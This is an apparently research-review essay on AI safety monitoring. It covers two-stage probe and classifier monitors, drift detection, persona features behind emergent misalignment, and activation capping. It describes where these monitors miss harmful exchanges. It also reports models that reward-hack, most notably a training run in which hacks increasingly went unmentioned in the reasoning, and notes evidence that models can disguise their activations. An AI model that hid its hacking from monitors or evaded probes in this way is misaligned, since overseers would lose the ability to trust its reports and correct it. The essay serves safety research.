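With a single threshold, a monitor can respond to a moderate score only by raising an alarm or taking no action. A two-stage check can instead pass the item to a slower, more accurate monitor. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computation but doesn't by itself turn away a harmless user. Operators can therefore set the first threshold much lower than they could if every alarm led to a refusal. Google and Anthropic have both built such systems around probes, but they treat the highest scores differently.

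### Google's two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues put a language model behind their cyberattack probe. Their rule has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

| Probe score | Decision |
|---|---|
| τ₁ or below | Treat the input as harmless |
| Between τ₁ and τ₂ | Ask the language model and follow its verdict |
| τ₂ or above | Treat the input as an attack |

The search for good thresholds starts with a system that sends every input to the language model. Each step then leaves more inputs to the probe, from either the top or the bottom of the score range, whichever adds less error per language model call saved. Some steps lower the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

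Kramár and colleagues report a weighted error rate of 2.64% for the probe alone and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. A combination that sent about 8% of inputs to Flash had a lower error rate than either alone, although an appendix gives the share as about 3%. Sending a random 8% would have given an error rate of 2.59%, so the improvement depends on choosing inputs that the probe gets wrong and Flash gets right. Such inputs exist because the two have different weaknesses. Flash flagged 14% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks and the probe flagged 7%, but the probe was worse at catching multi-turn attacks.

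Kramár and colleagues also report that combining a probe with Flash can beat Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. That system probably defers about 2% of inputs, since the probe costs almost nothing and deferring 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything. Beyond the best deferral rate, sending more inputs to the language model raised the error. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was also a worse second stage than Flash at every cost.

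The accuracy results are much less certain than the savings. The confidence intervals are wide, and those for most settings overlap. The researchers also chose the best setting using the test results, which makes it look slightly better than it would on new data. The test has a far higher proportion of attacks than ordinary traffic, so the share of inputs sent to a second check in real use could be quite different.

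### Anthropic's single low threshold

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores each exchange while the model is writing its answer. If the score passes a low threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which reads the text. This classifier is a version of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 that the researchers trained for the task. There is no upper threshold, so even exchanges with the highest probe scores get a second check.

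During training, the probe's score at each position is the average of its raw scores for the last 16 tokens. A raw score of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of harm. If one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2, the average is −1.4, which corresponds to a 20% probability. The high-scoring token alone would have given more than 99.9%. Sixteen tokens that each score 1 give 73%, so a run of moderate scores counts for more than one extreme score. Windows of about 16 tokens worked best, and much longer ones made the probe worse.

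In use, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number. The faster old scores fade, the more a lone spike raises the average. If the newest token gets a sixteenth of the weight, the spike in the example again produces an average of −1.4. If it gets half the weight, as in Google's test, the average jumps to 3.

Training also has to deal with labels that apply only to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin with an innocent question, and ordinary training would push the probe to score that question as partly harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the penalty at each position by the probe's own score there:

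loss = Σ wₜ · penaltyₜ, where wₜ = exp(zₜ) ÷ Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Here zₜ is the averaged score at position t, and penaltyₜ is the usual cross-entropy penalty, which grows as the prediction moves away from the label. For an exchange with three positions that score −3, −3 and 3, the loss is:

| True label | Plain average of the penalties | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.05 | 3.03 |

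The last position gets 99.5% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the probe is barely penalized for the low scores at the start. If it is harmless, the penalty for the one confident mistake is about three times as large as it would be in a plain average. This weighting suits a monitor that can interrupt an answer at any point, since a single high score is enough to trigger an interruption. Averaging and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best.

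For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above 0, and the classifier gives −4. A probe score of 2 then gives a final score of −0.7, and the exchange continues. A probe score of 6 gives 1.5, and the system refuses. The classifier can easily overrule a moderate probe score, but it needs a strongly negative score to overrule an extreme one. Google's upper threshold has a similar effect but is a sharp cut-off, since the language model can't clear an input whose probe score is above it.

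### What happens to a million exchanges

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. This was a shadow deployment, in which a system makes decisions on live traffic without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. For every million exchanges, that means:

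| Outcome | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| Passed by the probe with no second check | 945,000 |
| Escalated and then cleared | 54,500 |
| Escalated and flagged for refusal | 500 |

Only about one in 110 escalated exchanges ended in a refusal. The 500 refused exchanges include any real attempts to get help with weapons, so at most 500 harmless exchanges were refused.

A fair test compares the two-stage system with a single threshold that refuses the same number of exchanges. For example, a probe's scores for harmful and harmless exchanges might follow normal curves of equal width, with means three standard deviations apart. A threshold that refuses 500 harmless exchanges per million then catches 39% of harmful ones. A lower threshold that escalates 55,000 harmless exchanges per million sends 92% of harmful ones to the second stage. If the second stage recognises 90% of those, the system catches 83%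 of harmful exchanges with the same number of refusals. In this example, 53% of harmful exchanges score too low for the probe to refuse alone but high enough for a second check.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the two-stage system with the Haiku classifier running on every exchange, using about 7,000 stored exchanges from people trying to get past the safeguards. They set each system to refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The two-stage system could stop more of the attacks than the Haiku classifier, using about a hundredth of the compute.

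The new system needs little computation mainly because its first stage is a probe. An earlier Anthropic system instead used a separate language model, about a third of the size of the second-stage model, which read all the traffic and escalated about 10%. If running the second stage on everything takes 1 unit of computation, the earlier system took about 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43. A probe adds almost nothing, so the new system takes about 0.055. That is about an eighth as much, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1% of what running the model takes.

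There is less evidence that the probe made the system more accurate. The 0.05% refusal rate is far below the 0.38% of Anthropic's first system of this type, but the earlier two-stage system had a rate of only 0.036% in its first week. Paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the new system, compared with five in 569,000 on the earlier one. If the two systems were equally robust, the new one would do at least this well by chance about half the time.

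### What the second stage never sees

The second classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe escalates, so it can't catch a harmful one among the 945,000 that the probe passes. The whole system therefore can't have higher recall than the probe. This matters most when the probe has no signal to detect, as may happen with a model that sincerely holds a harmful belief. A probe that escalates 5.5% of all traffic would then escalate only about 5.5% of the harmful exchanges.

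Google's rule leaves confident scores unchecked at both ends, and some of them are wrong. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) shows this with probes that detect high-stakes conversations. It compares its own method with a rule used by McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, which sends a fixed share of each batch to a second model, choosing the inputs with scores nearest the middle of the batch. In one conversation, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The probe confidently scored this as low-stakes, so the rule didn't send it on, although the second model would have corrected the mistake. In another, the probe correctly scored a report on a wrist scan as low-stakes, but the rule sent it to the second model, which got it wrong.

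Pona and colleagues therefore try to predict how much a second check would help:

value = (second model's probability for the correct label) − (probe's probability for the correct label)

The value was close to +1 for the question about the car and −0.95 for the wrist scan. The correct label isn't available when a monitor is in use, so another probe was trained to estimate the value from the model's activations. The system requests a second check only when the estimate is above a threshold.

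With a strong second model and a limit of 35% of inputs, this method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the uncertainty rule, and its AUROC was 0.040 higher. With a second model that was worse than the probe on average, the accuracy gain was 6.6 points. When the second model's verdict replaces the probe's, sending every input to a weak model reduces the system to that model's performance. This method sent the weak model only about 35% of inputs, even when it was allowed to send 80%.

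These results may not carry over to a service like Anthropic's. The test sets were balanced between high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, and a limit of 35% is more than six times the share that Anthropic escalates. The estimates were also rough. Their rank correlation with the true value was only 0.33 when the second model was strong.

Pona and colleagues also measured how often a threshold fails on new data, using 500 random splits of the data and a target accuracy of at least 80%. When they accepted any threshold that reached 80% on the calibration data, the system fell short on new data in 44% of trials. Adding a statistical test cut this to 5.6%, but no threshold passed the test in a third of the trials, and in the rest the system sent 45% of inputs to the second model instead of 21%. The test also assumes that future traffic resembles the calibration data.

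### Mistakes that both stages make

A second stage removes a false alarm only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Suppose the first stage flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second, running alone, would flag 1%. If their mistakes are independent, the system refuses 0.05% of harmless exchanges, or 500 per million. If the first stage also flags every harmless exchange that the second would flag, the system refuses 1%, or 10,000 per million. This could happen if both stages react to technical vocabulary that ordinary biologists use.

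Misses shared by both stages are harder to fix. Lowering the first threshold would send more of these harmful exchanges to the second stage, which would still clear them.

Using activations for one stage and text for the other seems to help. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempts to get past the safeguards, the probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores had with each other. But the training data for both stages came from the same written rules about what is harmful, so both could miss a danger that the rules leave out. In Google's system, the probe reads the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is also the second stage, so both stages may fail if Flash doesn't recognise a request as an attack.

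Having the two stages check for different things can also reduce shared misses. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of a monitor for GPT-5 whose first stage only checks whether a conversation is about biology. Such a filter doesn't need to recognise harmful intent, so it can send the second stage a dangerous request that a probe for intent would miss. However, the second stage then has to check many ordinary biology questions.

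The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers that OpenAI has since added to two of its models, Sol and Terra. They cover sensitive subjects and can intervene before an answer is finished. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security vendor, an alarm pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. That would be another two-stage check with a probe-like first stage.

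The card reports that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because "potentially harmful" activity can include legitimate work. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can hinder harmless users, and lets them retry a prompt on a less capable model.

### A second test for Rose's borderliners

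The second classifier clears 54,500 of the 55,000 exchanges that Anthropic's probe escalates, so their users still get an answer. The escalated exchanges resemble Rose's "borderliners", people whom screening finds but doctors have no suitable way to treat, except that the second classifier provides a suitable next step. This also avoids the objection to pseudo-high-risk prevention, because exchanges with moderate scores get another test instead of the treatment meant for those with the highest scores.

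The second check has to be automatic to work on this scale. If people spent five minutes reviewing each escalated exchange, every million exchanges would take about 4,600 hours. For each exchange the classifier would have refused, they would also read about 109 it would have cleared, some of which would contain medical, legal or commercial secrets. An automatic check avoids most of this loss of privacy, but only if the operator doesn't keep every escalated exchange for staff to look at later. Keeping only those that the second check flags would reduce stored exchanges from 55,000 to 500 per million.

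Some cases will remain borderline however good the second classifier is. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack can ask the same question in the same words. The operator can't reliably distinguish them by the text or the activations, and needs to know something about the user. For example, OpenAI plans to reserve the most sensitive biological and cybersecurity capabilities of GPT-5.6 for "trusted defenders".

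## Monitoring and shifting the whole distribution

A second check can catch harmful conversations with moderate scores, but it is still applied to one conversation at a time. Rose's population strategy would act on the whole distribution of readings, even if no single reading is alarming. For an AI model, that means measuring whether its internal readings have shifted overall and, if so, moving them back.

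### Detecting a small shift

Drift monitoring compares the readings of a feature or probe between two versions of a model, or between two periods. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists the usual steps, which are to choose a baseline, measure how far current data differ from it, and flag the difference if it passes a preset threshold. So drift monitoring also uses a threshold, but applies it to a statistic of all the traffic.

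Suppose that a deception probe's scores for conversations follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a new version of the model raises every score by 0.1. One conversation wouldn't reveal the shift, because a random conversation with the new version outscores a random one with the old version only 53% of the time. But the average of 10,000 scores has a standard error of 1/√10,000, or 0.01, so the shift is ten standard errors. If the shift raises risk the way a higher score does in the earlier normal model, with a β of 2, harm increases by 22%.

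The average can miss a large change in a few conversations, so it helps to track a high quantile as well:

| Change in the new version | Average score | Conversations above the old 99th percentile, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| Every conversation scores 0.1 higher | 0.10 (10 standard errors) | 130 (3 standard errors) |
| One conversation in 200 scores 4 higher | 0.02 (2 standard errors) | 147 (nearly 5 standard errors) |

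The last column gives the number of alarms from a threshold set to flag 1% of the old traffic. These counts show that an ordinary threshold monitor also detects drift, though it is less sensitive to a small shift across the whole distribution.

These standard errors assume that conversations are independent. If a news story or the start of a school term affects many of them at once, the average is much less reliable. A correlation of 0.001 between conversations raises the average's standard error from 0.01 to 0.033, and a correlation of 0.01 raises it to 0.10, which is as large as the shift.

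When developers compare two versions, they can avoid this problem by giving both the same prompts. If the two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.9, then 1,000 shared prompts are as informative as 10,000 separate conversations with each version. But a fixed set of prompts can't reveal new kinds of use, so developers also need to watch real traffic.

### What a shift can mean

Readings and risk can change independently. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes two weaknesses of monitors that watch only a model's inputs: they can flag harmless shifts, and they can miss a change in the outcome that goes with a given input when the inputs stay the same. Monitoring internal features has similar weaknesses. Adding a fraud warning to a chatbot's instructions could raise the deception score of every conversation without making the chatbot less honest. A model could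 also begin to act on a level of activation that used to have no effect.

Some real shifts are much larger than 0.1 standard deviations. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) measures them along the Assistant Axis, a direction that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual role as a helpful assistant (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, *The Assistant Axis*, 2026). When the original model read the answers of several fine-tuned versions (versions with some further training), one version's answers were about 0.06 standard deviations further from the Assistant end, and others were 0.48 to 0.54 further. When the version with the 0.06 shift did the reading instead, the shift was about 0.63, so a developer who looked only at its text would have seen about a tenth of the shift.

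Fine-tuning itself may cause part of such a shift. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares 24 copies of a small Qwen model, each fine-tuned to have a different trait. On 50 neutral prompts, all 24 shifted partly in the same direction, and this shared component made up about half the length of each shift. Traits that should have been opposites, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, did not produce opposite shifts even with the shared component removed. A developer who sees a deception feature rise after fine-tuning should therefore check whether it also rises after harmless fine-tuning.

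### Adding up one user's conversations

An operator can also average the scores of all of a user's conversations. This is still a high-risk strategy, because it looks for individuals, but it lets the operator respond to a user whose conversations all have moderate scores.

Suppose a user seeks help with a fraud in 50 conversations, each scoring 0.5 standard deviations above the typical level. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless conversations has a 3.4% chance of flagging each of these. If the scores are independent, a threshold on the average of all 50, set to flag 1% of harmless users, catches 89% of users like this one.

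But some harmless users, such as crime novelists or security researchers, may score higher than others month after month. If the scores of a harmless user's conversations have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, recall drops from 89% to 19%. With 10 million users, a 1% false-positive rate also means flagging about 100,000 harmless people. Limiting that number to 1,000 would reduce recall to 43% even if the scores were independent.

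Tracking a user across conversations reduces privacy more than a monitor that keeps nothing after each conversation ends, because the operator has to link conversations to a person and keep some record of them. The operator could delete the text and keep only a running total, for instance nine-tenths of the old total plus the latest score, but then nobody could find out why a total was high, and the user couldn't contest it. A proper review requires the text, and since the operator can't know in advance whose total will become high, it has to store everybody's conversations for a while.

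Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists account enforcement among the model's safeguards, so at least some developers already act against users as well as individual requests. But people who intend harm can spread their requests over several accounts, so most of the loss of privacy falls on novelists and researchers.

### Persona features before and after fine-tuning

The best evidence that a shift in average activation can reveal a change in a model comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For example, after GPT-4o learned to give wrong advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly.

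Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause by comparing GPT-4o's features before and after such training:

1. They gave both versions the same 44 prompts and computed how much the average activation of each of 2.1 million features had changed.
2. They kept the 1,000 features that had risen most.
3. They steered the original model towards each feature to see which ones caused misbehaviour, and steered the fine-tuned models away from them to see which ones reduced it.
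4. They read the texts that most strongly activated the ten features with the largest effects.

The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. The change in its average activation separated every misaligned model in their comparison from every well-behaved one.

The feature also rose before misbehaviour showed up in ordinary tests. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, each mixing good and bad ones in different proportions. Misbehaviour appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the computer code was bad. The feature's average activation had already risen substantially when 5% of the examples were bad and the misalignment score was still 0%. It also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main test but showed more deception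 and more sabotage of oversight on other tests.

The separation was perfect partly because Wang and colleagues were looking for features that rise in misaligned models. But they also ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that reveal misalignment, and the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100. They acknowledge that the task was fairly easy. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, and the fine-tuning was brief, so the features probably kept their meaning.

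A feature's average activation can rise because the feature is slightly stronger on most tokens or extremely strong on a few. Comparing quantiles would distinguish these cases and show whether a monitor of extreme activations could have detected the change.

Later work by Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, supports the main finding. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature could make well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of cases or return misaligned models almost to normal.

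The directions also seem stable enough to track. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and can still steer the finished model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the relevant directions before any misaligned fine-tuning. A developer could therefore choose in advance which directions to watch.

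Once a developer has found such a shift, more training can sometimes reverse it. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned by learning to write insecure code and trained it on correct code for 35 steps of four examples each. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to their original level after 180 steps.

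### Persona vectors and prevention during training

A developer can also track traits without a sparse autoencoder by using persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Lu and colleagues describe these as directions that researchers extract from a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and can use to detect changes caused by fine-tuning.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether such shifts predict behaviour in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training data that moved the model's activations further along the "evil" vector consistently made the model express that trait more strongly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a monitor that Nghiem and colleagues built from four kinds of fine-tuning data. When they tested it on three new kinds, including risky financial advice,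 it almost never confused harmful fine-tuning with harmless fine-tuning.

This monitor detected drift at about the same point in training that the model's answers became measurably misaligned. So internal readings don't always give an earlier warning than behaviour, although the toxic persona feature did. They can still be easier to collect, or useful when nobody knows which questions would reveal the problem.

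Persona vectors can also help prevent a shift. In preventative steering, developers add the vector for a trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning, then remove it before using the model. Because the added vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it. This is close to a population strategy, since it changes what the model learns and so affects every later conversation.

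Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this on three models. They fine-tuned the models on data that encourages false statements (hallucination) and measured how often the models then complied with harmful requests from a standard test. The table compares no steering with the strongest steering they used:

| Model | Harmful compliance, no steering | Harmful compliance, strongest steering | Hallucination score, strongest steering |
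|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 22% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 4% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91% | 6% | 70% |

Without steering, fine-tuning raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%. Steering against hallucination reduced harmful compliance much more than it reduced hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that the steering may mostly have undone damage from the fine-tuning data, which had greatly weakened the models' refusals.

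Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. Llama's harmful compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while its compliance on a different set of unsafe prompts fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. The larger Qwen model's compliance on that second set rose from 42% to 59%. General knowledge scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of steering strengths, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed these changes. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

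### Lowering every score or cutting off the tail

The normal model allows a direct comparison between shifting a distribution and truncating it. Suppose one intervention lowers every score by 0.1 standard deviations, and another reduces every score in the top 1% to the level where the top 1% begins. Suppose also that lowering a score by either method reduces the risk to that of a conversation that had the lower score from the start. The share of harm each one prevents then depends on β, which measures how steeply risk rises with the score:

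| β | Lower every score by 0.1 | Cap the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 18% | 23% |
| 3 | 26% | 63% |

Shifting every score works better than capping when the score is a weak predictor of harm, but worse when it is a strong one. Capping also interferes far less, lowering the average score by only 0.0034, about a thirtieth as much as the shift, and leaving 99% of conversations alone. This is a large advantage for a feature with harmless uses, such as recognising a lie in a novel.

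The same difference exists for individual tokens. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, write p for how far a token's activations point along a direction and compare two operations:

addition: p becomes p + s

cap: p becomes the smaller of p and τ

Here s is a fixed amount, negative to weaken the feature, and τ is the highest value allowed. Addition changes every token, while the cap changes only those with readings above τ. Meek and colleagues applied these methods to a direction for reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. In a Qwen model that wrote code, they cut reward hacking significantly without a comparable loss of ability. They also noticed that readings along this direction were especially volatile just before the model hacked, and then examined whether peaks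 predict hacking better than averages.

### Capping the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues introduced activation capping to keep a model in its usual role. They had three models answer questions in 275 other roles, such as a ghost, a bard or a consultant. The Assistant Axis is the direction from a model's average activations in those roles to its average activations when it answers as itself.

Models can move along this axis without any attack. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, all three stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with coding, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. A model that had moved away was more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn (correlation 0.39 to 0.52). But distance from the Assistant isn't harmful in itself. Models playing an angel or a demon were about equally far from it, but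 the demon gave more harmful answers.

Because high readings on this axis are the safe ones, the cap is a minimum. At each chosen layer, it changes the activations h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the reading and τ is the minimum. If τ is 10, a reading of 7 becomes 10 and a reading of 12 stays the same. Lu and colleagues had to apply the cap at several neighbouring layers to get a useful effect (8 of 64 in a Qwen model and 16 of 80 in a Llama model).

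Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play a character who would help with something harmful. Without capping, such prompts had drawn harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. At that rate, roughly a quarter to a third of the prompts would still get harmful answers. They also used these same tests to pick the best of many settings, so the results on new prompts could be slightly worse.

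In practice, capping the Assistant Axis is partly a population strategy, although it resembles Rose's high-risk strategy in cutting off one end of a distribution. The cap sets a minimum reading. Lu and colleagues tried minimums at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of a collection of readings that included all the role-playing, and the 25th gave the best balance of safety and ability. That is about the average reading of the model's ordinary answers. If ordinary readings are normally distributed around that minimum, the cap changes half of them and raises their average by 0.4 standard deviations.

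This is some evidence that acting on moderate readings can help, but the result doesn't hold for every direction. When Lu and colleagues capped a closely related direction in the Qwen model, a cap at the 1st percentile seemed to work better than one at the 25th, although capping that direction prevented fewer harmful answers overall.

A minimum based on one group of conversations can also be wrong for another. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set on English don't transfer to other languages. If a model's normal readings in some language are below the English minimum, the cap will constantly alter ordinary answers in that language. Stability in short coding conversations also doesn't guarantee stability in long ones. *ContextEcho* (2026), which measures behaviour instead of activations, finds that some models drift from their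 usual persona over coding sessions with thousands of steps. A single reminder largely restored the intended manner.

### Small costs on all use

An intervention that changes ordinary answers needs much better evidence of safety than one that changes only rare ones. Lu and colleagues tested knowledge with 1,400 questions. Suppose that on 5% of such questions, only one of the two models, capped or uncapped, answers correctly. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then about 0.6 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a real loss of half a percentage point, which would mean five million more wrong answers in every billion.

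Side effects may also appear in behaviour that nobody tested. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. Many followed the same pattern, with answers becoming either longer and more detailed or shorter. This makes them easier to predict, but a user who asked for a short answer would still notice them.

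Capping also hides drift in readings taken along the axis after the cap, because none can fall below the minimum. An operator could still monitor drift by recording how many tokens the cap changes and by how much. A rise in either number would show that the model was drifting, even if the cap was still preventing the bad behaviour.

### Suppressing a sign without removing its cause

Lowering a reading may not lower the risk, although the comparison so far has assumed that it does. If the reading is only a sign of the risk, a developer can suppress it without removing what Rose calls the causes of incidence.

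Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), includes an example. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when a model's written reasoning can affect its reward. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

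In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the fall in mentions.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 1,260 hacks at the end for every 1,000 at the start, and the number of silent hacks rose from 112 to 459. Someone who counted only the words associated with hacking would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

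The Gemini case concerned text, not features, and a model might respond differently to a penalty on an internal reading. But the danger is the same, since training against a probe can reward behaviour that the probe misses. Meek and colleagues cite evidence that models can learn to disguise their activations, so they use their probe only while the model is running and never as a training target.

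A cap that operates only during use gives the model no training signal to evade it. Developers can still unintentionally create a weaker pressure toward evasion. If they try 20 versions of a training recipe and keep the one with the lowest average deception reading, they favour models that are more honest, but also models in which the feature detects deception less reliably.

Removing bad examples from the training data carries less of this risk, because it acts on the cause and doesn't reward a low reading. Whichever method developers choose, they need a measure that wasn't used to select or train the model. In Google's run, the solutions provided that measure. They showed more signs of hacking while the reasoning mentioned it less.
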